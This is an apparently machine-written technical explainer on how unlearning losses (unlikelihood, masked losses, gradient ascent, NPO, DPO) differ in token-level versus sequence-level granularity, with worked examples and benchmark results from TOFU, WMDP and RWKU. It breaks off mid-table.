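# Token-level and sequence-level training signals for teaching language models what not to say

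## What the granularity of a training signal means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program builds a reply by choosing one word at a time according to those probabilities. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, so the models can produce text that their developers would rather keep out of replies, such as a private person's name or the steps for culturing a pathogen. Further training can make such output less likely. Researchers call this training machine unlearning when it targets a piece of knowledge.

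A developer can penalise the particular words that are unwanted, penalise the whole response that contains them, or train only on acceptable responses and penalise nothing. These approaches differ in granularity, which is how finely the training signal can vary across parts of a response. The choice matters because it can affect whether the unwanted content comes back when a user asks in different words, and whether the model writes worse after training.

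### How a model assigns probability to text

Models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, most of them smaller than a word and larger than a character. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

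p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

With only three candidates and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product over positions:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a user asks who received a clinic's first transplant, and the model answers, "The clinic's records show that Halvorsen received the first transplant in March." Only the name is unwanted. The other eleven words are ordinary ones that the model will need for other replies. Count each word as one token, though a real vocabulary would probably split the name into two or three. If the model gives each ordinary word a probability of 0.8 and the name 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8¹¹ × 0.5, or about 0.043.

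Training can make the answer a hundred times less likely by cutting the name's probability from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaving the other words alone, or by multiplying every word's probability by 0.68, which lowers the name to 0.34 and the ordinary words to about 0.55. The full answer is equally improbable in both cases. In the second, though, the model still produces the name a third of the time once it reaches that point in the sentence, and it is less likely to produce the ordinary words everywhere else.

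Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is the negative logarithm of the product above. It uses the gradient of this loss to update the network's parameters. At the logits, one step raises the logit of the token that occurs in the training text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so the logit barely changes if p is already 0.99. The same step lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

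### One coefficient for every token

The losses that people use to remove output look quite different on paper, but the chain rule puts them all in one form. If a loss L depends on a response only through the log-probabilities of its tokens, then

∇L = −Σₜ cₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with one number cₜ for each position. A positive cₜ pushes the token's probability up. A negative cₜ pushes it down, and that part of the update is the negative gradient. The formula appears, with cₜ under the name "gradient coefficient", in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, organised a long survey around it. In ordinary training the coefficient is 1 for every token, whatever that token contributes to the meaning.

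Granularity then has an exact sense: it is how freely the coefficients may differ within one response. A loss that depends only on the probability of the whole response depends on the sum of the log-probabilities, and the derivative of a function of a sum is the same for every term. All twelve words have to share one coefficient. A token-level penalty has no such tie. For the Halvorsen answer, the simplest version of each method gives these coefficients:

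| Training signal | Each of the eleven ordinary words | "Halvorsen" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the answer | +1 | +1 |
| Token-level penalty | 0 | −1 |
| Sequence-level penalty | −1 | −1 |
| Rejection-based method | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains zeros because a rejection-based method discards the answer and trains on responses that pass a filter. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes a typical set-up for mathematics problems, which draws 192 completions per prompt, keeps the ones that a verifier marks correct, and fine-tunes on those. In the transplant case, "The clinic's records do not give the name of the first recipient" might pass, and each of its twelve words would get +1. Training on this response raises the probability of "do" at the point where the original answer had "show". The response does not contain the context "The clinic's records show that", so training on it changes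 the probability of "Halvorsen" in that context only indirectly, through parameters that the two contexts share.

Real methods scale the −1 entries. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), multiplies the −1 on the name by a factor that depends on the name's current probability, while negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the shared −1 by a factor that depends on the whole response. A penalty's coefficient can be treated as the product of a token weight, which sets how strongly the penalty applies at that position, and a factor that comes from the shape of the loss. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, write the penalty this way, as a weighted sum of token losses, and point out that setting every weight to 1 gives back the sequence-level objective. Weights can also fall between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for the name and 0.2 for "transplant".

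Sequence-level and token-level penalties can also differ in the size of the update. Many implementations divide the loss by the response's length, which would give the name a signal of −1/12 under a sequence-level penalty, compared with −1 under a penalty on the name alone. Two methods with the same learning rate may therefore penalize the name with very different strength. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their selection of tokens changes the effective size of the gradient, and regard this as intentional.

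### Four choices behind every method

A developer has to decide whether to label a word, a span, a response or something broader as bad. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, set the task of forgetting everything about a person, which they distinguish from forgetting the answer to one question or unlearning a behaviour. Even word-level labels involve judgement. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, divide tokens into forget-specific ones, such as names and dates, and structural ones, such as function words and punctuation. "Halvorsen" and "that" are easy to classify, but "March" is harder because the date of an operation might identify the patient. Yüce and colleagues concede that this split may be only approximate in natural language.

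The developer next decides what to compute the loss on, which can differ in granularity from the label. A filter that searches for the string "Halvorsen" uses a word-level label, but if the developer throws away every response that contains it, the training signal covers whole responses. Conversely, a judge can mark a whole answer as bad, and a scoring method can then be used to select which tokens to penalise. Method names are an unreliable guide to the training signal. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline called DPO (direct preference optimization, which normally compares a preferred response with a rejected one), but this baseline is plain supervised training on answers like "I do not know". Its formula gives every token of those answers a positive coefficient, so there is no negative gradient.

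Training signals also differ in the source of their text, which can be a fixed dataset or the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of rejection sampling with the same coefficients. One sampled its responses once, from the starting model, and the other kept sampling from the model as it changed. They performed similarly early on, but the second ended clearly ahead on two benchmarks.

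Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, found that the source of the text matters in unlearning too. They used gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with its sign reversed, to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget famous people. The score for recalling those people fell from 79.6 to 41.4 after training on Wikipedia text, and to 41.9 after training on descriptions that the model had written itself. The score for related facts that the model should have kept fell from 90.7 to 68.1 with the Wikipedia text, but only to 79.0 with the model's own. On Phi-3, a smaller model, the model's own text caused much more forgetting than the Wikipedia text and slightly more damage to related facts.

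Even when the loss is coarse, the source of the text can help confine the training signal to particular words. The data might also contain the same answer with "one patient" in place of "Halvorsen". If each word of that version gets +1 and each word of the original gets −1, the pushes on the first five words cancel exactly, because those words have identical contexts.

Finally, training needs a restraint that keeps the model near its starting point. Two common ones are ordinary training on a retain set (text on which behaviour must stay the same) and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the reference model. Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent alone, with retain-set training, and with a KL term, and the versions that used retain data did better. Another restraint is to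 limit which parameters can change. When Jin and colleagues repeated gradient ascent on Llama 3 with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small add-on to the weights, the recall score for the targets fell only to 61.3, compared with 41.9 without LoRA. The loss was the same in both cases, and a gap of about twenty points is large enough to hide the difference between token-level and sequence-level losses if a comparison also changes the restraint.

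### Three benchmarks

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, uses 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). Since the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The researchers can therefore train a second model on only the pairs to be kept, the retain set, and check whether the unlearned model behaves like it, which is impossible for most real knowledge.

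*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions written by experts on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions target knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of something dangerous. The paper gives 4,157 questions, while recent work such as *TULIP* (2026) uses 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the usual setup, in which the forget set consists of technical papers and documents and the retain set is Wikipedia text. Success means lower accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, with accuracy preserved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. WMDP is an awkward test of granularity because its forget set is ordinary technical prose in which no one has marked the dangerous words.

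RWKU, a benchmark from Jin and colleagues, measures how well a model forgets 200 real, famous people. It supplies only each person's name, not a forget set, so researchers using it have to find or generate the training text. It tests forgetting with 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which use devices such as role play, synonyms and other languages. Another 11,379 probes test whether the model retains neighbouring facts. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer that appears, in order, in the model's output.

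### What the scores measure

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting each for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer more probability than the wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and of a model that never saw the forget set could come from the same distribution. Higher is better, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. But a p-value also depends on the number of questions. The 1% split has 40 and the 10% split has 400, so a gap too small to detect on the 1% split can count as failure on the 10% split.

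Model utility measures how well the model keeps what it should not forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each on the retain set, on real authors and on world facts, so it drops towards zero if any one of them does. Neither "model utility" nor "forget quality" has a fixed meaning across the literature. In *TULIP*, model utility is a plain average of ROUGE scores. Yüce and colleagues use "forget quality" for the percentage drop in a judge model's score, so their 95.2 cannot be compared with a TOFU p-value of 0.05.

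Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower values mean more predictable text. The Halvorsen answer starts at a perplexity of 1.3. Both ways of making it a hundred times less likely raise its perplexity to 1.9, so we can't tell from the perplexity of unwanted text whether the model has stopped producing the name or become worse at grammar.

A paraphrase test uses wordings of the question or answer that were absent from training. These tests are needed because a penalty lowers a token's probability in particular contexts. Training may suppress "Halvorsen" after "The clinic's records show that" but leave it likely at the start of "Halvorsen was the first transplant patient". Wang, Jing and colleagues test rephrased questions and aliases for the subject. They also go beyond rewording to test reversed relations and one-step inferences, such as asking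 for the birthday of Prince Charles's son after training against the son's name. Yüce and colleagues score each question by the worst result over all its paraphrases, which is stricter than averaging because a user needs only one successful wording to get the fact.

Fluency covers coherence, repetition and lexical diversity. Coherence means that sentences make sense and answer the question. Researchers usually measure it by using a judge model to compare the new model's replies with the original's, where a 50% win rate means no change. For repetition, Jin and colleagues compute the entropy of two- and three-word sequences in replies to general instructions. Entropy falls when a few sequences make up most of the text, as when an answer about an author's career in Maini and colleagues' experiments trailed off into "running running running". Lexical diversity is the range of words across many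 replies. A model that gave every user the same well-formed sentence would have lost this diversity, even though no single reply was repetitive.

Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. In Yüce and colleagues' TOFU results, the JensUn method lowered MMLU accuracy only from 66.6 to 65.3, but it lowered the entropy score from 546 to 236 and the win rate to 11%.

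## Token-level penalties: unlikelihood training and masked losses

Token-level penalties entered language modelling as a way to reduce repetition. Language models in 2019 tended to repeat themselves when they always chose the most likely next word. One model, continuing a sentence about the languages in a song's lyrics, named a few and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that 43% of four-word sequences in text generated this way were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing.

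Ordinary training has no term that singles out a particular wrong token, so they added one. At each position t, their loss is

−log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − α Σ log(1 − p(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)), summed over the tokens c in a set Cₜ

The first term is ordinary training and the second is the unlikelihood loss. The set Cₜ holds the negative candidates, the tokens to make less likely at position t, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues used as candidates every token that had already occurred in the text, except the actual next token. After "The clinic's records show that", for example, the candidates are those five words. This choice needs no human labels. To remove a name instead, a developer would put "Halvorsen" in the set at the position where it occurs and leave the set empty everywhere else.

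### The push on one logit

At a single position, unlikelihood training lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, p, whereas gradient ascent lowers it in proportion to 1 − p. Both results follow from the chain rule, using the derivative of p with respect to its own logit, p(1 − p). Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so the product is p. Gradient ascent minimises log p, whose derivative is 1/p, so the product is 1 − p.

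| Probability of the unwanted token | Push under unlikelihood | Push under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both losses also raise every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, and these increases add up to the decrease in the unwanted token's logit. The coefficient cₜ is −1 for gradient ascent, whatever the unwanted token's probability p, and −p/(1 − p) for unlikelihood, which is −1.5 at p = 0.6 and about −0.01 at p = 0.01.

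Unlikelihood is thus a saturated loss, because its gradient on the logits shrinks as the token becomes less likely. With a two-token vocabulary and a step size of 0.1 on the logits, gradient ascent takes about 12 steps to lower the unwanted token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, while unlikelihood takes about 4,500. If training stops at 0.01, the model still has a 63% chance of producing the token at least once in a hundred attempts. Gradient ascent, however, pushes hardest when the token's probability is already near zero, which is partly why it can make a model collapse into gibberish.

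The penalty's effect also depends on whether the unwanted token is the one in the training text. In Welleck and colleagues' setting it is not, so ordinary training already lowers the token's logit in proportion to p, and the penalty brings the total to (1 + α)p. With α = 1, the penalty only doubles the reduction from ordinary training. "Halvorsen" is the token in the text, so ordinary training raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a developer kept the ordinary term and added an unlikelihood term with α = 1, the two would balance at p = 0.5, where the name started. The penalty therefore has to replace the ordinary term at that position.

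Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, shows that an unlikelihood penalty can add little to ordinary training. He trained a small model to translate sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and used a program to identify the next tokens that would break the notation's rules. After a tenth of the training, models with an unlikelihood penalty on those tokens scored 3.6 to 11 points higher than models without it. The lead then shrank because ordinary training also made the forbidden tokens less likely. With limited training data, ordinary training cut the probability on those tokens from 14% to under 2% within the first sixth of the run.

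As the probability p of the unwanted token approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, but its gradient at the logits stays bounded. Zhang proves that the absolute pushes on all the logits sum to 2p, and so never exceed 2. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, warn instead that the gradient on the other tokens explodes, because it contains the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 at p = 0.99. They recommend a very small weight on the penalty, such as 0.0001. But that factor multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which at that point add up to only 0.01, so the total upward push is 0.99. A small weight may still be sensible for Mu and colleagues, for a different reason. They penalise every token of wrong solutions that they selected for being highly predictable, so most of the tokens are near the top of the table above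 and get close to the largest possible push, whether or not they contributed to the error.

### Penalising text that the model wrote

Welleck and colleagues recognised that the token-level loss is limited by the text it is computed on. That text comes from a dataset, so the loss lowers the probability of a repeated word only in contexts that a human wrote. Humans don't write "We're going to crash. We're going to crash. We're going to crash", so the penalty never applies where it would help most, after a model has started looping.

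Their second version has the model continue a 50-token opening from the dataset by 100 tokens, then applies the unlikelihood loss to each token in a repeated four-word sequence. It differs from the first version in the source of the text, which the model now generates. They called this "sequence-level" unlikelihood, but it is still a token-level penalty in the sense used here, because the loss has a separate term for each position. A token outside any repeated sequence gets a coefficient of zero, and two penalised tokens in the same continuation get different coefficients if their probabilities differ.

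They trained a 16-layer model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and spent 1,500 further updates on the second version, half of them on the penalty. These are the results on held-out articles when the model always chose the likeliest next word:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Unlikelihood on dataset text | 28.3% | 26.91 |
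| Unlikelihood on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human writing | 0.6% | – |

Training on the model's own text removed more repetition and did not raise perplexity. Training on dataset text did raise it, probably because the method chose which words to penalize too crudely. In real articles, about half of all words have already appeared in the previous 128 words, so a penalty on all earlier words often falls on a reasonable choice for the next word.

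Crowdworkers comparing pairs of continuations preferred the model with the dataset penalty to the ordinary one in 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. They preferred the model trained on its own text in 71% of comparisons and the combined version in 82%. They still preferred human writing to the combined version 64% of the time.

The method also reduced repetition in an existing model, but left it worse at predicting text than ordinary fine-tuning would have. Fine-tuning the medium-sized GPT-2 with the penalty on text it generated cut repeated sequences from 50.6% to 4.2%, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 20.75 to 18.49. Fine-tuning on the same articles without any penalty brought perplexity down to 15.82, which is a fairer baseline than the original model because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra training.

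In a side experiment that bears on granularity, Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens chosen at random from the model's own text instead of the repeated tokens. Penalising 10% of them cut repetition from 42.9% to 25.3% on the validation articles and slightly improved perplexity. Penalising 90% left repetition at 43.4%, raised perplexity from 24.6 to 26.5, and halved the number of different words the model used across its continuations, from 10,600 to 5,300. Penalising the tokens in repeated sequences worked far better than either, reducing repetition to 13%. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations as it writes, the 90% random penalty did reduce repetition, from 49.5% to 23.1%. Welleck and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

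### Repetition and contradiction in dialogue

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to chatbots, penalizing several kinds of token. These included tokens that continued a phrase copied from the conversation so far and tokens that continued a phrase repeated within the reply. On persona-based small talk, penalizing both reduced copying by 69% and repetition within replies by 89%, while perplexity hardly changed. The largest effect was on ELI5, a collection of questions that need long answers, where repeated phrases fell from 61.7% to 5.5% and perplexity rose from 21.0 to 21.4. Human judges also preferred these answers.

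Penalising one fault sometimes made another worse. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, penalising only copied phrases cut copying from 44.1% to 22.9% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%.

They also tried to correct the model's overuse of common words by weighting the penalty on each word by how far the model's use of it exceeded human use. The most frequent words made up 49.1% of the model's output and 40% of human text. Closing the gap took a very strong penalty, which raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4 and reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the human ones. A penalty a tenth as strong lowered the share to 43%, with a perplexity of 12.5. No single use of "the" is a mistake, so a penalty on common words has to make many good uses less likely in order to change the overall rate.

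Contradiction was the most ambitious target, because no list of words defines it. Li and colleagues took sentence pairs that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory, trained the model normally on the consistent replies, and applied unlikelihood to every token of the contradictory ones. Before this training, contradictory replies had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones (harmless but unrelated) had 36.7. The model therefore gave contradictions much higher probability, probably because they share so many words with the sentence they contradict. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, and the model gave the neutral reply a higher probability than the contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

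The effect was weaker in whole conversations. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model favoured the neutral reply 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. Both tests score existing replies, so it is unclear how much of this effect would appear in replies the model writes itself.

Still, the model learned something about meaning, not just vocabulary. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said that they did not like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after a speaker said that they did. Many replies in the labelled data were right after one sentence and wrong after another. The ordinary loss could therefore restore any probability that the penalty took from "love" and "running" in general, leaving only the changes that depended on the earlier sentence.

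### Keeping risky text in view

A language model learns to predict each token in a training document and also uses that token as context for predicting later ones. Removing a toxic document prevents both, and a model that has never read toxic text may be poor at recognising it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proposed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which keeps high-risk tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them.

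A classifier first marks each token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. High-risk tokens stay in the context, where the model can use them to predict later tokens, but their own loss is either masked to zero or replaced with the unlikelihood loss. Masking gives a high-risk token a coefficient of 0, so it doesn't penalize the token. A rejection-based method also gives the token a coefficient of 0, but masking keeps the +1 on the low-risk tokens around it.

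For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took the open model OLMo 1B from shortly before the end of its training and repeated the last 4 billion tokens with about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts swapped in. The posts came from documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's own training data, so the model had seen little like them. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and these scores divided the Reddit text into 97 million non-toxic tokens, 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones.

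The masked version had no loss on the definitely toxic or possibly toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones. Wang and colleagues compared these with a model trained normally on all of the Reddit text, a model trained only on its non-toxic sentences, and the original OLMo. They measured the toxicity of each model's writing by having it continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations automatically. They measured understanding by training a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations and testing how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

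Normal training on the toxic posts produced by far the most toxic writing. The original model wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity, and training on the non-toxic sentences alone did not improve its recognition. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the model trained normally on everything, while writing much less of it. This advantage remained after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In shorter runs with between 20 and 320 million toxic tokens, masking benefited more from the larger amounts than unlikelihood did. With masking, the model's understanding of toxicity kept improving as the amount grew, and its writing became only a little more toxic.

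The two versions differed more clearly in fluency, but only on Reddit text. Perplexity on unseen text from OLMo's usual sources was 10.82 with masking and 10.83 with unlikelihood. On harmless Reddit text, it was 17.14 with masking, 17.91 with unlikelihood, and 17.19 for the model that saw only the non-toxic sentences. The original model, which had none of this Reddit text in its last stretch of training, scored 18.78. Unlikelihood therefore improved the model on harmless Reddit text, but only about half as much as masking did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moves the model away from Reddit's style as a whole, including its harmless parts.

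They also ran a test closer to removing a piece of knowledge. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers in TOFU, without the questions, and marked the fictitious authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Replies that contain an author's name | Fully correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary, names included | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

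The untrained model scores high on names because it copies them from the question. Models trained with either version of SLUNG mostly stopped doing this and wrote sentences such as "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit" instead. They lost some accuracy, but much less than one would expect if suppressing a name also destroyed the facts attached to it. However, these models had never learned to produce the names, so the experiment doesn't test removal, which is probably harder than prevention.

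Masking also works at larger scale, at least for knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder, which also kept the model from reading them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. Masking required about three times as much as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a topic after training. The placeholder required about thirteen times as much as RMU. Masking's smaller advantage looks like a drawback of SLUNG's aim, which is to let a model read a subject without learning to write about it. Such a model has presumably formed some useful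 representations of the subject, and an attacker can build on them.

### When the label is wrong

No classifier labels every token correctly, and a wrong label does more harm under unlikelihood than under masking. Suppose that in some context a harmless word comes next a fraction q of the time, and that the classifier wrongly flags it in a fraction ε of those cases. If training continues until the pushes on the word's logit balance, the word ends up with these probabilities:

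- masking: q(1 − ε) / (1 − qε)
- unlikelihood: q(1 − ε)

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.25, masking gives the word a probability of 0.75 and unlikelihood gives it 0.6. Masking drops the flagged cases from the count, whereas unlikelihood counts each of them as evidence for some other word. The gap is widest for fully predictable words, such as the second half of a set phrase, where q = 1. Masking then leaves the probability at 1 for any error rate below 100%, and unlikelihood lowers it to 1 − ε. In real training, the same context rarely recurs often enough for the probability to reach these values, but each loss still pushes it toward its value.

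The formulas also explain why masked names nearly disappeared in the TOFU test. If the classifier flags a word every time, ε = 1 and both expressions are zero. Masking has no term that directly lowers a name's probability, but training on answers that open with "She" or "As a writer" makes those words more probable where a name might have gone, and so makes the name less probable.

A mistaken penalty affects ordinary words especially strongly, because the unlikelihood push equals p and a fluent model gives ordinary words a high p. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) raises this problem for training against flawed reasoning, where punctuation and spaces would receive the strongest push. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, applies unlikelihood only to a few selected tokens of a failed answer, on the grounds that the rest often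 contains valid syntax and correct algebra. When Mu and colleagues added a penalty on whole wrong solutions to training on correct ones, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 26.2% to 25.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with SLUNG. They restricted unlikelihood to the definitely toxic tokens because penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly degraded the model. This complicates the comparison between 17.14 and 17.91, since the two models differed in both their loss and which tokens counted as risky. The restriction should have favoured unlikelihood, but unlikelihood still did worse.

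Masking some harmless text by mistake is tolerable, but it does some damage. Rathi and Radford deliberately lowered their classifier's threshold so that it masked a growing share of harmless text along with the medical text. Larger models could still learn the harmless material from what was left, though they performed worse on it. When they instead flipped some labels at random, so that medical tokens slipped through as well, even a small increase in the error rate made the filtering much less effective.

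### Faults that no single token carries

A classifier that reads the surrounding text can label a token according to context, so it can mark "virus" as risky in a virology paper and harmless in a computer security paper. Contradictions are harder to label this way. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a speaker mentions twelve years in real estate, and the contradictory reply repeats the sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12". The penalty applied to every word in the reply, though a label on "fifteen" alone would have described the fault better. The reply's perplexity rose from 3.1 to only 17.6, compared with an average of 248.9. In "I love running", no single word is clearly at fault. One could blame "love", but "running" is equally wrong if the speaker loves only swimming.

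Some faults can't be pinned to particular tokens. A model that has stopped naming Halvorsen might instead say that the first transplant went to a retired ferry captain from a particular village who later wrote a book about the operation. Each detail fits many people, but together they identify Halvorsen. A labeller could flag the last detail, which completes the identification, but the model can give the same details in another order, so that an unflagged one completes it. Flagging all three would teach the model to avoid such details even where they are harmless. Omissions are even harder to label, because a reply about a drug's dose that leaves out an essential warning contains no token to flag.

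Even in a formal language, where software can check each token exactly, a sequence of valid tokens can still be invalid as a whole. Zhang blocked every token that would break the rules of his notation, but under a tight length limit, 74 of 1,132 outputs still ended before they were complete.

The alternative is to score the finished response. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) proposed this for faults whose negative candidates are hard to construct, such as toxicity, which an external classifier could score. The model writes a continuation, which gets a single reward, and training raises the probability of all its tokens if the reward is above the batch average and lowers it if the reward is below. The paper tested this on repetition. With a small GPT-2 that always chose the most likely word, adding this signal to unlikelihood training on the model's own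 text cut repeated four-word sequences from 5.6% to 0.9% and slightly lowered perplexity. There was no gain when the model sampled its words more freely. Rewarding each token separately, depending on whether it belonged to a repeated phrase, worked less well than a single reward for the whole text. But token labels capture repetition easily, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on toxicity or contradiction, which the paper left for later work.

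## Sequence-level penalties: gradient ascent, NPO and DPO

A sequence-level penalty needs only one label per response, so a developer can target a contradiction, or a set of details that together identify someone, without deciding which tokens to penalize. But every token in the response gets the same coefficient. Gradient ascent is the simplest such penalty, and its coefficient is always −1.

In the Halvorsen answer, most of this pressure falls on ordinary words. The pressure on a token's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the name and 0.2 for each of the other eleven words. Those eleven words together get 2.2, about 80% of the total.

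### Collapse on TOFU

*Negative Preference Optimization* applied gradient ascent to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had been trained on TOFU's author profiles. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% splits, it never reached 0.05. Model utility dropped to zero, and the answers turned into gibberish. Forget quality still rose and then collapsed when the researchers added ordinary training on the retain set. Stopping early can catch the peak, but they found no pattern in when it occurs.

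Forget quality falls along with utility because a model that never saw the forgotten authors writes fluent wrong answers, not gibberish.

The loss causes the collapse, because gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no lower limit. Cutting a response's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² improves the loss by as much as cutting it from 1 to 10⁻⁶. Training therefore keeps suppressing responses at full strength even when the model would practically never produce them, and each update also changes parameters the model uses for other text.

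### From DPO to NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a restrained form of gradient ascent derived from direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on human preferences. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict how highly people would rate a response. It then trains the language model to maximise this predicted rating, the reward r(x, y), minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

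That objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it. But DPO assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels in the difference. With y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and σ for the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the DPO loss is

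−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

An unlearning dataset has unwanted responses but no preferred ones. *Negative Preference Optimization* therefore drops the term for y_w and rescales what is left:

−(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] ) = (2/β) log( 1 + [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^β )

This is the loss that DPO would give if the preferred response always kept its original probability. It can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to what training can gain by making a response less likely. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(y | x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

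W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

where both probabilities are those of the whole response. The coefficient at every position is therefore −W. Training starts from the reference model, so W starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, W stays at 1 whatever happens to the response, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

### How one token can switch off the penalty

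The weight depends on how far the whole response has fallen, and β sets how quickly it reacts:

| Response's probability relative to the reference model | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 1 |
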